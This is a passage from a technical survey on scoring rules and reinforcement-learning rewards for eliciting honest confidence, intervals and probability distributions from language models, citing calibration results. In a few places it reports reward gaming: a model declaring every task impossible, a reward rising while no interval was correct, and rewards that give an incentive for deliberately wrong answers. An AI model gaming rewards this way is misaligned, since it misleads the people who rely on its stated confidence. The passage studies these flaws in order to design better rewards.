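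The confidence term thus barely reduced accuracy on the training tasks. However, the drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 makes the improvement look larger than it is. Always stating 62.1% confidence would bring the error to zero, yet the average Brier penalty would be 0.235, not much worse than the RLCR model's 0.21. The trained model distinguishes easier questions from harder ones, but only moderately well.

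Outside the training domain, confidence and accuracy still typically differed by more than 20 percentage points. This was about half the original model's gap, whereas training on correctness alone had widened it. Averaging over several datasets can also make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. The model trained only on correctness always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

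The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Another comparison model earned half a point for abstaining and was then asked for a confidence at test time. Its calibration error was 0.31, which is not surprising, since an abstention reward elicits only whether the model's belief is above or below one threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

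Examples written by a stronger model can improve the analysis. When Damani and colleagues showed the mathematics model 500 of them before reinforcement learning, its ranking score rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

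### Training on all thresholds at once

Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, against larger models from 2025 that were only prompted for their confidence. It answered 39.5% of the problems correctly, and GPT-5 answered 68.0%. Their calibration errors were similar, at 0.177 and 0.160, but the smaller model's ranking score was 0.902, compared with 0.706 for GPT-5. Training on correctness alone gave the small model an accuracy of 36.1% and a calibration error of 0.560.

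The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model answered 5.8% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.459, nearly all of which must be overconfidence because so few answers were correct. Wu and colleagues describe this error as comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) and Grok 4 (0.307); GPT-5's was 0.098. Still, the small model's ranking score rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704, so it had learned something about which of its answers to trust.

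They also tried weights that emphasize thresholds near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). This gives a logarithmic score with limits on the stated confidence and a bonus large enough for the score to be sound. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with these weights had a calibration error of 0.075, against 0.032 for the model trained with equal weights. But its ratio of correct to wrong answers rose more when it abstained at a range of thresholds, by 1.320 against 1.153 on a logarithmic scale. That fits the emphasis on extreme thresholds, although the two runs also used different training algorithms.

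For long solutions, Wu and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in each step and combined these into one number, which they scored against the final answer. Multiplying ten steps at 80% gives 11%, while taking the minimum gives 80%. Training with the minimum produced better step confidences than training with the product, with a ranking score of 0.788 versus 0.741. Neither reward elicits the individual step confidences, because different sets of them can earn the same reward. With the product, for example, one step at 11% and nine at 100% earn the same reward as ten at 80%.

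### Separating the confidence from the answer

A designer can also remove the incentive for wrong answers by keeping the confidence score from ever influencing the choice of answer. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model already trained for correctness and applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the ranking score was only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned to state its average accuracy.

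A second network can supply the confidence instead. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trains a "critic" alongside the model to predict the reward that a response will receive. The critic minimizes squared error, so with a correctness reward its best prediction corresponds to the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of the response as the confidence. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the stated confidence, and its ranking score was similar at 0.881. On SimpleQA, the critic was worse calibrated, with an error of 0.665 compared with 0.459 for the stated confidence.

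The critic is less useful within a response. Because it is trained to predict whether the whole solution will succeed, its prediction falls when the model identifies a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contains the mistake.

### Confidence that stays at a few values

Later experiments suggest that the RLCR reward works less well on models that start out uniformly confident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three recent models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its ranking score did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average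 confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had seen signs of the same weakness in Qwen3-8B, which had a calibration error of 0.23 and a ranking score of 0.58 on HotpotQA after RLCR.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to sampling. Training can reinforce only the numbers the model states, and they prove that the push on each number is at most proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose a model is right half the time on some type of question but says "95%" in 99 of 100 responses. Saying "50%" instead would raise its expected reward by 0.45², or about 0.2, but the model rarely samples that number, so it gets little reinforcement for it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy was mostly between 0.69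 and 0.81. The runs had received little tuning, so a better setup might have changed the model's confidence.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each one 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A response's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that are correct. If 60% are correct, a correct response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. These targets still average 0.6, the honest confidence for the question as a whole. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model practices stating low numbers. Across 16 benchmarks, this training improved both calibration and ranking for five different reinforcement learning methods.

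*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that no redesign of the reward can solve the problem as long as the model samples its confidence as text. It proposes reading the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens instead. Because this number varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly by gradient descent, without waiting for the model to sample a better one.

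## Rewarding intervals for numerical answers

A confidence number suits an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. If the question is how many millions a bridge cost, almost any exact figure is wrong, so an interval such as "87 to 113, 80% sure" is more useful. A single belief has many 80% intervals, and whether a suitable reward exists depends on which one the designer wants.

### Quantiles and the pinball score

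The τ-quantile of a belief is the value that the quantity is below with probability τ. If a model gives a 90% chance that the bridge cost less than 113 million, then 113 million is its 0.9-quantile. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

The pinball score elicits a quantile. For a report r and an outcome y, it is:

- −τ(y − r) if the outcome is above the report
- −(1 − τ)(r − y) if the outcome is below the report

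At τ = 0.9, a report loses 0.9 points for each unit it is too low and 0.1 points for each unit it is too high, so the model does best to aim high. To see how high, raise r by a small amount d. The model gains τd if the outcome is above r and loses (1 − τ)d if it is below. If F(r) is the believed probability that the outcome is below r, the expected score changes by

τ(1 − F(r))d − (1 − τ)F(r)d = (τ − F(r))d.

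Raising the report r improves the expected score while F(r) < τ and worsens it once F(r) > τ. The best report is therefore the τ-quantile, where F(r) = τ.

The designer can also measure misses on another scale. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting give the general form of the score, which replaces r and y with g(r) and g(y) for any increasing function g. A logarithm works for positive quantities because the 0.9-quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 0.9-quantile. The logarithm helps if a model answers questions about both interest rates and populations, since population errors in the millions would otherwise far outweigh the interest rate errors.

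### The central interval

The central 80% interval runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile and leaves a 10% chance on each side. Asking for it is the same as asking for two quantiles, so the sum of two pinball scores elicits it. Write α for the probability left outside the interval, here 0.2. Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score that Robert Winkler published in 1972. For an interval from a to b, it is

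−(b − a) − (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

For an 80% interval, the model loses 1 point for each unit of width and, if the outcome falls outside the interval, 10 points for each unit of distance between the outcome and the nearer end. If the upper end is at the 0.9-quantile, moving it up by one unit always loses 1 point and saves 10 points one time in ten, so the model gains nothing on average by moving it.

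The table shows the expected scores for a model whose belief is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

| Interval | Coverage | Cost of width | Expected cost of misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 38% | 10.0 | 39.6 | −49.6 |
| 87.2 to 112.8 (honest) | 80% | 25.6 | 9.5 | −35.1 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | 40.0 | 1.7 | −41.7 |

Brehmer and Gneiting show that Winkler's score is essentially the only choice for a designer who wants a score that treats high and low misses alike and doesn't change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

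When the answer is a small count, an honest model's intervals may cover more than the requested share. Suppose a model gives the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 are all valid central 80% intervals with an expected score of −3, but their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. Because the expected scores are equal, the score gives the model no incentive to choose the narrowest interval.

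### The likeliest interval of a fixed length

A designer can instead fix the length and ask for the interval of that length most likely to contain the outcome, called the modal interval. A reward of 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise elicits it, because the expected reward is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that essentially no other score elicits the modal interval.

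The modal interval shows where a belief is concentrated but not how strongly. For a normal belief with a mean of 100, the best interval of length 10 is 95 to 105, whether the standard deviation is 2 or 10. Under that belief, the interval has a 99% chance of containing the answer if the standard deviation is 2, and a 38% chance if it is 10. The model can report this probability by adding a confidence, as in "95 to 105, 38% sure". The interval then counts as an answer that is right or wrong, and the RLCR reward elicits both the interval and the confidence.

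### Any interval with 90% coverage

Prompts often ask for "a range that you are 90% sure contains the answer", which leaves the choice of interval to the model. No score elicits such a range if the model reports only one range. The table shows the probability of two intervals under two beliefs about a bridge's opening date.

| Belief | 1880–1900 | 1885–1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief A | 90% | 95% |
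| Belief B | 90% | 85% |
| Even mixture of A and B | 90% | 90% |

Both intervals are correct reports at the mixture, so they would have to tie for the best expected score there. But under belief B, 1885–1905 covers too little and must score lower than 1880–1900, and under belief A it can at best tie. The expected score at the mixture is an average of the expected scores under the two beliefs, so 1885–1905 scores lower there and the intervals can't tie.

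This argument uses a refinement of the convexity condition. If two beliefs share a correct report, the correct reports for a mixture of them must be exactly those that are correct under both. A developer who asks a model for any 90% interval and scores it with Winkler's formula trains the model to give the central one.

The result changes if the model reports every suitable interval. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, distinguish between reporting one correct value and reporting all of them, and prove that the full set of intervals with at least 90% coverage is elicitable. A scoring rule can elicit this set by treating each possible interval as a separate question and applying the abstention rule with a threshold of 0.9. Listing an interval earns 0.1 points if it contains the outcome and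 loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is its coverage minus 0.9. The model does best to list the intervals with more than 90% coverage and leave out those with less. For a bridge's opening date, it could do so by naming the earliest acceptable end year for each start year, which is a much longer report than one interval.

Fissler and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no property with several correct values can be elicited both one value at a time and as a complete set. Quantiles can be elicited only one value at a time. For example, if a model assigns probability one half to a bridge having opened in 1894 and one half to 1984, every year from 1894 to 1984 is a median. The pinball score gives all these years the same expected score, and no score elicits the complete range.

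A common format gives a best estimate and a margin, such as "100 ± 16, 90% sure". If the designer fixes the midpoint at 100, the margin is elicitable because it is the 0.9-quantile of the distance between the outcome and 100. Fissler and colleagues find that the interval is generally not elicitable if the midpoint depends on the model's belief, such as when it is the model's mean.

### The shortest interval

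Users often want the shortest interval that has the requested coverage. For a symmetric belief with a single peak, this is the central interval. For a lopsided belief, the two can differ considerably. Suppose a model's belief about the cost of a repair is an exponential distribution with mean 10, so smaller costs are always more likely than larger ones. Its central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30.0, which leaves out the most likely costs, those below 0.5. Its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23.0.

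For continuous quantities, the shortest interval passes the convexity test, yet Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is not elicitable for many realistic sets of beliefs. One of their examples, which they take from Frongillo and Kash, compares two beliefs:

- The first spreads a probability of 0.9 evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 0.1 evenly between 2 and 5.
- The second spreads the 0.9 evenly between 0 and 2 instead, and the remaining 0.1 as before.

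Their shortest 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. Mixing any share of the second belief into the first, however small, moves some probability to between 1 and 2, so the interval from 0 to 1 no longer reaches 90% and the shortest interval becomes 0 to 2. No score can elicit the shortest interval, for the same reason that none can elicit the highest possible cost. The two reports would have to have the same expected score at a share of zero, where only 0 to 1 is correct.

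Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result beyond these beliefs, which may look artificial. It holds for any class that contains a belief with empty stretches on both sides of a suitable shortest interval, along with the shifted, stretched and mixed versions of that belief.

For counts, the shortest interval isn't elicitable even if every belief has a single peak at the same known value. Suppose two beliefs both give 7 a probability of 0.87 and 6 a probability of 0.05, but the first gives 8 a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.01. The interval 6–7 is a correct shortest 90% interval under both beliefs, while 7–8 is correct only under the first. In an equal mixture of the two beliefs, 7–8 contains exactly 90% and is also correct, which leads to the same contradiction as in the bridge example.

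Mixtures of bell curves, which have no ranges with zero probability, remain an open case. A designer who assumes that all beliefs are symmetric with one peak can use Winkler's score, because the shortest interval is then the central one.

### Rewarding coverage and charging for length

A simpler reward gives 1 point if the interval contains the outcome and subtracts c points per unit of length. The expected reward is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, minus c times the length. Extending the interval by a short step adds the probability in that step and subtracts c times the step's length. For a belief with one peak, the best interval is therefore the region where the probability density exceeds c.

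A scoring rule can elicit this region, but the region's coverage depends on the belief. The table uses c = 0.05 and normal beliefs with a mean of 100.

| Standard deviation | Best interval under the reward | Its coverage | Its length | Length of the central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 to 102.0 | 96% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 96.7 to 103.3 | 90% | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 95.2 to 104.8 | 67% | 9.7 | 16.4 |
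| 7 | 96.4 to 103.6 | 39% | 7.2 | 23.0 |
| 10 | a single point | 0% | 0 | 32.9 |

At a standard deviation of 10, the density never exceeds 0.04, so the penalty for any interval's width exceeds the reward for its coverage. The model scores best by naming a single point, so the least certain model reports the narrowest interval, which a user would read as near certainty. To get 90% coverage, the designer would have to set c to about 0.1 divided by the standard deviation, but that depends on the model's belief, which the designer can't see.

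Winkler's score also penalizes length, but its penalty for missing the answer grows with the distance of the miss. The benefit of moving an endpoint outward therefore depends on the total probability beyond it, which fixes the interval's coverage. With a fixed reward for containing the answer, the benefit depends only on the probability density at the endpoint.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward with a similar flaw. It asked AI agents partway through a task to give an interval for how many more tokens, or how much more money, they would need to finish. If the interval contained the true amount R, it scored 1 minus its length divided by R, with a minimum of 0. Otherwise it scored 0. Dividing by R makes the score independent of the unit, so a model doesn't lose points just because the numbers are large. But the probability that the best interval, the one with the highest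 expected score, contains R still depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose the model expects to need 1,000 more tokens and, for simplicity, the score always divides the length by 1,000. If the model's belief is a normal distribution, the best interval has about an 87% chance of containing R when the standard deviation is 100 tokens, but only about 55% when it is 300. Even for a nearly flat belief, the best interval would be only about 500 tokens long.

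In *REC-RL*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a vision-language model for giving a range that contained the true number of objects in an image, with more points the closer both ends were to the truth, so the best possible range has zero width. They used the range to improve counting, not to express uncertainty. With a low weight on the range reward, the average counting error of a 3-billion-parameter model fell slightly, from 5.62 to 5.48 objects. *Range-GRPO* (2026) mentions both projects in a short survey of training signals built on ranges.

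### Computing the interval from quantiles

A designer who wants the shortest interval can elicit several quantiles or a full distribution and compute the interval from them. In the repair example, the model could report its quantiles at 0%, 5%, 90% and 95%, each scored with a suitable elicitation rule. A program would then compare the two 90% intervals they define, 0 to 23.0 and 0.5 to 30.0, and show the user the shorter one. More quantiles give the program more intervals to compare, so the result is closer to the shortest interval, and a full distribution gives it exactly. The reward doesn't depend on the length of the displayed interval, so the model gains nothing by shortening it.

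*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies this idea to a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. The network learns a set of quantiles, and a program searches for the narrowest run of neighboring quantiles that spans the required share. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, uses seven quantiles to form central 50%, 80% and 90% intervals around a median, and combines the intervals' Winkler scores with the median's absolute error.

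### How well language models state intervals

Models without special training usually give intervals that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On 500 test questions, intervals meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time, on average across several small commercial models.

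Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed GPT-4o-mini's coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues propose that this happens because of a "perception tunnel", in which the model uses only a random slice of its belief in each response, as if that slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, for example, coverage levels off near 65% however high the requested level is.

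If this is right, a developer can recover the full belief by asking the same question many times. For a 99% interval, they would take the 0.005-quantile of the lower ends and the 0.995-quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method works if their assumption holds. The flat coverage fits the assumption, but it would also fit a model that ignores the requested percentage and writes intervals of a habitual width.

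GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities showed more uncertainty than its written intervals did. Epstein and colleagues had the model give the power of ten as a single whole number, then collected its most probable answers until their probabilities added up to the requested confidence level. These sets covered the true answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels. Compared with the written intervals, these wider sets improved the Winkler score from −238 to −191 at 99% but worsened it from −28 to −33 at 90%.

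Correcting the intervals afterward with conformal prediction worked better. This method uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth lies outside the model's intervals, then widens every new interval by a margin that would have made the intervals contain the truth for the requested share of those questions. This brought coverage close to the requested level for all the models and raised GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score at 99% to −109. The coverage guarantee holds only on average and only for new questions of the same kind. The margin is the same for every question, so the method doesn't teach the model which questions are hard.

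Larger and more recent models do better but are still overconfident. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the annual silver shortage. The models could search older news articles. Their 90% intervals contained the true value from 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three of the models at several confidence levels. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these three widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not by enough.

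Most models did worse on large numbers, covering more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Coverage also depended on the prompt. GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% of answers when the prompt asked for 90% intervals and 68.2% when it named no percentage. Still, all the models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were further off, so the widths carried some information about difficulty.

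Qin and Andriushchenko also apply Winkler's score to the logarithms of the endpoints and the outcome, which shows differences between models that coverage alone would not. GPT-5.1's intervals contained slightly fewer of the answers than GPT-5.4's, but its score was clearly better because it placed its intervals more efficiently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals and still missed 32% of the answers.

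When agents misestimate their own costs, they mostly guess too low. Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments, and in all 20 combinations the intervals were too low more often than too high. Honest central intervals would miss equally often on both sides. On software tasks, the intervals contained the actual cost only 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, but these low rates are harder to interpret because the scoring rule sets no coverage level to compare them with.

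In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) propose a stricter test for financial forecasts. A model gets only information available at the time of the forecast and gives an 80% interval for a stock's return later that day, which they score with Winkler's formula. They have published only a pilot, with 33 forecasts for three technology stocks on one day, and it provides little evidence about coverage. They report 83% coverage for several models that made three forecasts each, although three forecasts can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

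### Training on interval scores

Researchers still rarely train language models to write intervals by rewarding them with a proper interval score. In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko wrote that their logarithmic version of Winkler's score is well suited to reinforcement learning, but they left the experiment to future work.

In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict how many tokens it would take to finish a box-pushing puzzle, using the flawed reward for reinforcement learning. Before training, the model's intervals contained the true number 10.5% of the time. Supervised training on example intervals raised this to between 26% and 53%, depending mostly on how wide the examples were, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 47%. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either declared every task impossible or wrote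 answers in an invalid format.

A rising reward did not always mean better intervals. When Lin and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B, the reward rose from 0.006 to 0.155, yet none of the model's intervals contained the true cost. The reward had other components, and the model had learned to recognize most of the puzzles it could not finish. On a warehouse-management task, by contrast, 78.5% of the trained Qwen model's intervals contained the true value.

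Training on the pinball score is more common in models that output numbers directly. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces a language model's text output layer with one that produces several quantiles, and trains it on the pinball score. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) argues that computing all the quantiles from one shared summary of the text can create a bottleneck, and uses special quantile tokens instead. The incentive is sound in both cases, but these models are specialized predictors, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would learn to write honest intervals.

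*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also uses the pinball score, but leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small separate predictor to estimate quantiles from the model's internal states, and scores them against answers sampled from the model. The predictor therefore learns the distribution of the model's answers, whether or not those answers are accurate.

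Other projects use reinforcement learning but differ in what they train or reward:

- Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, train for both coverage and short intervals, and get close to the requested coverage, but their model reads tables of data instead of text.
- Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, reward a language model for accurate estimates of prices and of carbohydrates in meals. In the version that subtracts the absolute error, the critic's prediction of the reward is an estimate of how far off the answer will be.
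- *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) derives intervals from the spread of a model's sampled answers. Coverage of its 90% intervals was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.15 after supervised training, though only after a separate step had rescaled the spread.

A developer who trains on the pinball score with standard GRPO would also have to remove the algorithm's division by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues did for stated thresholds. Suppose the goal is the 0.9-quantile and the sampled reports for a question lie close together. Raising a report by one unit adds 0.9 points to its score if the outcome is above all the reports, and subtracts 0.1 points if the outcome is below them all. The division makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, so the model would drift toward its median, where the outcome is equally likely to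 fall on either side. Removing the division restores the nine-to-one ratio, but questions with large numbers would then dominate training unless the developer also uses a logarithmic scale.

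## Rewarding lists of answers and full distributions

The possible answers to some questions, such as which disease a patient has, don't lie on a scale, so an interval makes no sense. A model can instead list several candidates, with or without a probability for each. A list that gives every possible answer a probability is a full distribution.

### Plain lists

If any list that contains the truth earned a full point, the model would do best to list everything. The reward therefore has to shrink as the list grows. An obvious choice is a reward of 1/s for a list of s answers that contains the truth, and zero for a list that misses it. The expected reward is then the average probability of the listed answers. This average can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so no list has a higher expected reward than that answer alone.

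Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* and call the reward pointless for lists. In their example, ten of a hundred possible answers each have a probability of 0.1. Listing all ten is clearly the most informative report, but its expected reward is 0.1, the same as for naming any one of them.

Milder discounts can make a list the best report. One common choice, 1.6/s − 0.6/s² for a list of s answers, gives 1 point for a correct single answer, 0.65 for a pair that contains the correct answer and 0.47 for a list of three that does. A pair then beats the best single answer if the second answer is more than 54% as likely as the first. The coverage of the best list still varies with the model's probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best report is a pair with 80% coverage. For 0.6 and four answers at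 0.1, it is a single answer with 60% coverage. Researchers still use size-discounted rewards, as in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026).

The designer can also fix the list's length at k and award 1 point if the list contains the true answer, which elicits the k answers the model considers most likely. The ImageNet image-recognition challenge used this approach with five answers. But when every list has five answers, readers can't tell from its length how sure the model is.

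### Charging for each answer

Suppose a model reports a list of answers and receives a reward of 1 if the list contains the truth, minus c for each answer on the list. Adding an answer with probability p raises the expected reward by p − c, so the model should list exactly the answers with a probability above c. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this field, gives the result as a lemma. In effect, the reward applies the bounded version of Chow's rule to each possible answer separately, with c as the threshold. If no answer has a probability above c, the list is empty, which amounts to abstaining.

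As with the charge for an interval's length, the coverage depends on the belief. The table uses c = 0.1.

| Believed probabilities | Answers listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.12, 0.08 | 3 | 92% |
| 0.4, and twelve answers at 0.05 | 1 | 40% |
| twenty answers at 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

A user who sees one answer can't tell whether the model is 95% or 40% sure of it.

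The charge works better for a designer who cares about average coverage over many questions. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes two standard aims: the fewest misses for a given average length, and the shortest average length for a given rate of misses. Chzhen and colleagues show that using the same probability threshold for all questions achieves both. Suppose half the questions are easy, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and half are hard, with 0.5, 0.32, 0.1 and 0.08. A charge of 0.15 gives one answer on the easy questions and two on the hard ones, so the average length is 1.5 and the average coverage is 90%. Requiring 90% on every question would take three answers on the hard ones and raise the average length to 2. But the shorter lists cover only 82% on the hard questions. The right charge also depends on the mix of questions, so the designer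 has to find it from data.

### The smallest list with 90% coverage

To guarantee coverage on each question, a designer might ask for the smallest list of answers with at least 90% coverage. The honest report is easy to work out by sorting the answers from most to least probable and adding them one at a time until their total probability reaches 90%. A scoring rule can elicit this list when there are only two possible answers, but no rule can when there are three or more.

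Call the answers A, B and C, and consider beliefs near (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If A has a probability of at least 0.9, the honest report is "A". If A falls slightly below 0.9, the model has to add the likelier of the other two, so the report is "A, B" or "A, C". The three regions meet at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). All of them are convex and have straight borders, so the list passes the convexity test, but the score differences at the borders contradict one another:

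1. "A" and "A, B" must tie wherever A has a probability of exactly 0.9 and B is likelier than C, however the remaining 0.1 is split. This is possible only if "A, B" has the same advantage over "A" when the truth is C as when it is B. Its expected advantage is therefore k × (0.9 − P(A)), where P(A) is the probability of A and k is a positive number.
2. By the same argument, the expected advantage of "A, C" over "A" is m × (0.9 − P(A)), with m positive.
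3. Subtracting, "A, B" beats "A, C" by (k − m) × (0.9 − P(A)).

If k and m are equal, the two pairs tie whatever the model believes. If they differ, the same pair wins whenever A's probability is below 0.9, even if its second answer is the less likely one. The choice should depend on whether B is more likely than C, but it doesn't in either case.

The regions form a T-shaped junction, in which the border between the two pairs ends partway along the straight side of the region for "A". Frongillo and Kash use a junction like this as an example of a pattern that no power diagram contains. Relaxing the request to accept any two-answer list with 90% coverage doesn't help, because "A, B" and "A, C" are then both correct at (0.88, 0.06, 0.06) and at all beliefs close to it. The two lists must then have equal expected scores throughout that area, and therefore everywhere.

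As with intervals, the model could report every list that has enough coverage. For numerical questions, Fissler and colleagues show that the collection of all sets of values with 90% coverage generally determines the whole distribution, so the designer may as well ask for the distribution directly.

### Scores for full distributions

The Brier and logarithmic scores extend easily to more than two outcomes. Write qᵢ for the reported probability of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The scores are:

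- Brier score: −Σ(qᵢ − yᵢ)²
- logarithmic score: ln q for the true answer

With two outcomes, this Brier score is twice the yes/no version. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. At a belief of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.46 and an expected logarithmic score of −0.80. The exaggerated report (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) lowers these to −0.525 and −0.97.

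The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true answer, while the Brier score also depends on how the report divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If the first answer is true, (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a Brier score of −0.32 and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a score of −0.24. The first report scores lower because it concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong answer.

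Neither score accounts for distance between numerical answers. Suppose a bridge opened in 1894. One model gave 1893 and 1895 a probability of one half each, and another did the same for 1793 and 1995. Both have a Brier score of −1.5 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity, since neither gave 1894 any probability. The continuous ranked probability score, which Matheson and Winkler published in 1976, tells them apart. If F(x) is the reported probability that the value is at most x, the score is

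−∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the true value y is at most x, and 0 otherwise. This is the yes/no Brier score for the question "is the value at most x?", added up over every x. The first model scores −0.5 and the second −50.5. A report that puts all its probability on one year scores minus the distance to the truth.

The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology. A program can estimate the penalty by drawing random values from the reported distribution, averaging their distances from the truth, and subtracting half the average distance between two of the values. The subtraction keeps the score from penalizing an honest spread as if it were an error.

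### Every proper score comes from a convex function

One construction gives all the proper scores for distributions. For a yes/no question, let G(p) be the expected score of honestly reporting a belief p. Under the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5.

If the report stays at 0.9 while the belief varies, the expected score is linear in the belief, so its graph is a straight line. The line touches the curve at p = 0.9, where the report is honest. It can't rise above the curve at any other belief, because a model with that belief would then do better by reporting 0.9 than by being honest. At a belief of 0.7, for example, the line is at −0.25 and the curve at −0.21. A curve that has such a line at every point is convex, which means it bends upward.

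The construction also works in reverse, so a designer can start with any smooth convex curve and take its tangent at r. The tangent's height at p = 1 is the score for reporting r when the answer is yes, and its height at p = 0 is the score when the answer is no. For the Brier curve, the tangent at 0.9 has height −0.01 at p = 1 and −0.81 at p = 0, which are the Brier scores −(0.9 − 1)² and −0.9². An honest report always gets the best expected score, and if the curve has no straight stretches, it is the only report that does.

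With more outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over the possible beliefs, and the score for reporting q when answer i is true is

S(q, i) = G(q) + ∇G(q) · (eᵢ − q),

where ∇G(q) is the slope of the surface at q and eᵢ is the belief that is certain of answer i. The logarithmic score comes from G(p) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy and Savage, and the general version to Gneiting and Raftery. The expected loss from a dishonest report is the gap between the surface and the tangent. A designer can therefore make errors in some range of beliefs more expensive by bending the surface more sharply there.

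Under a strictly proper score for distributions, a model gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. A program can then compute any property of that belief from the report, including the smallest 90% list.

However, the score may barely penalize small errors that change the computed property. At a belief of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the smallest 90% list has one answer. If the model instead reports (0.89, 0.055, 0.055), the program shows two answers, but the model loses only 0.00015 points. Chzhen and colleagues warn that lists computed from estimated probabilities often miss their coverage target on individual questions.

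### When there are too many answers to list

A model can write out a probability for each of five multiple-choice options, but not for every person who might have directed a film. It has to choose a few answers to list, and this choice brings back the incentive to give wrong answers on purpose.
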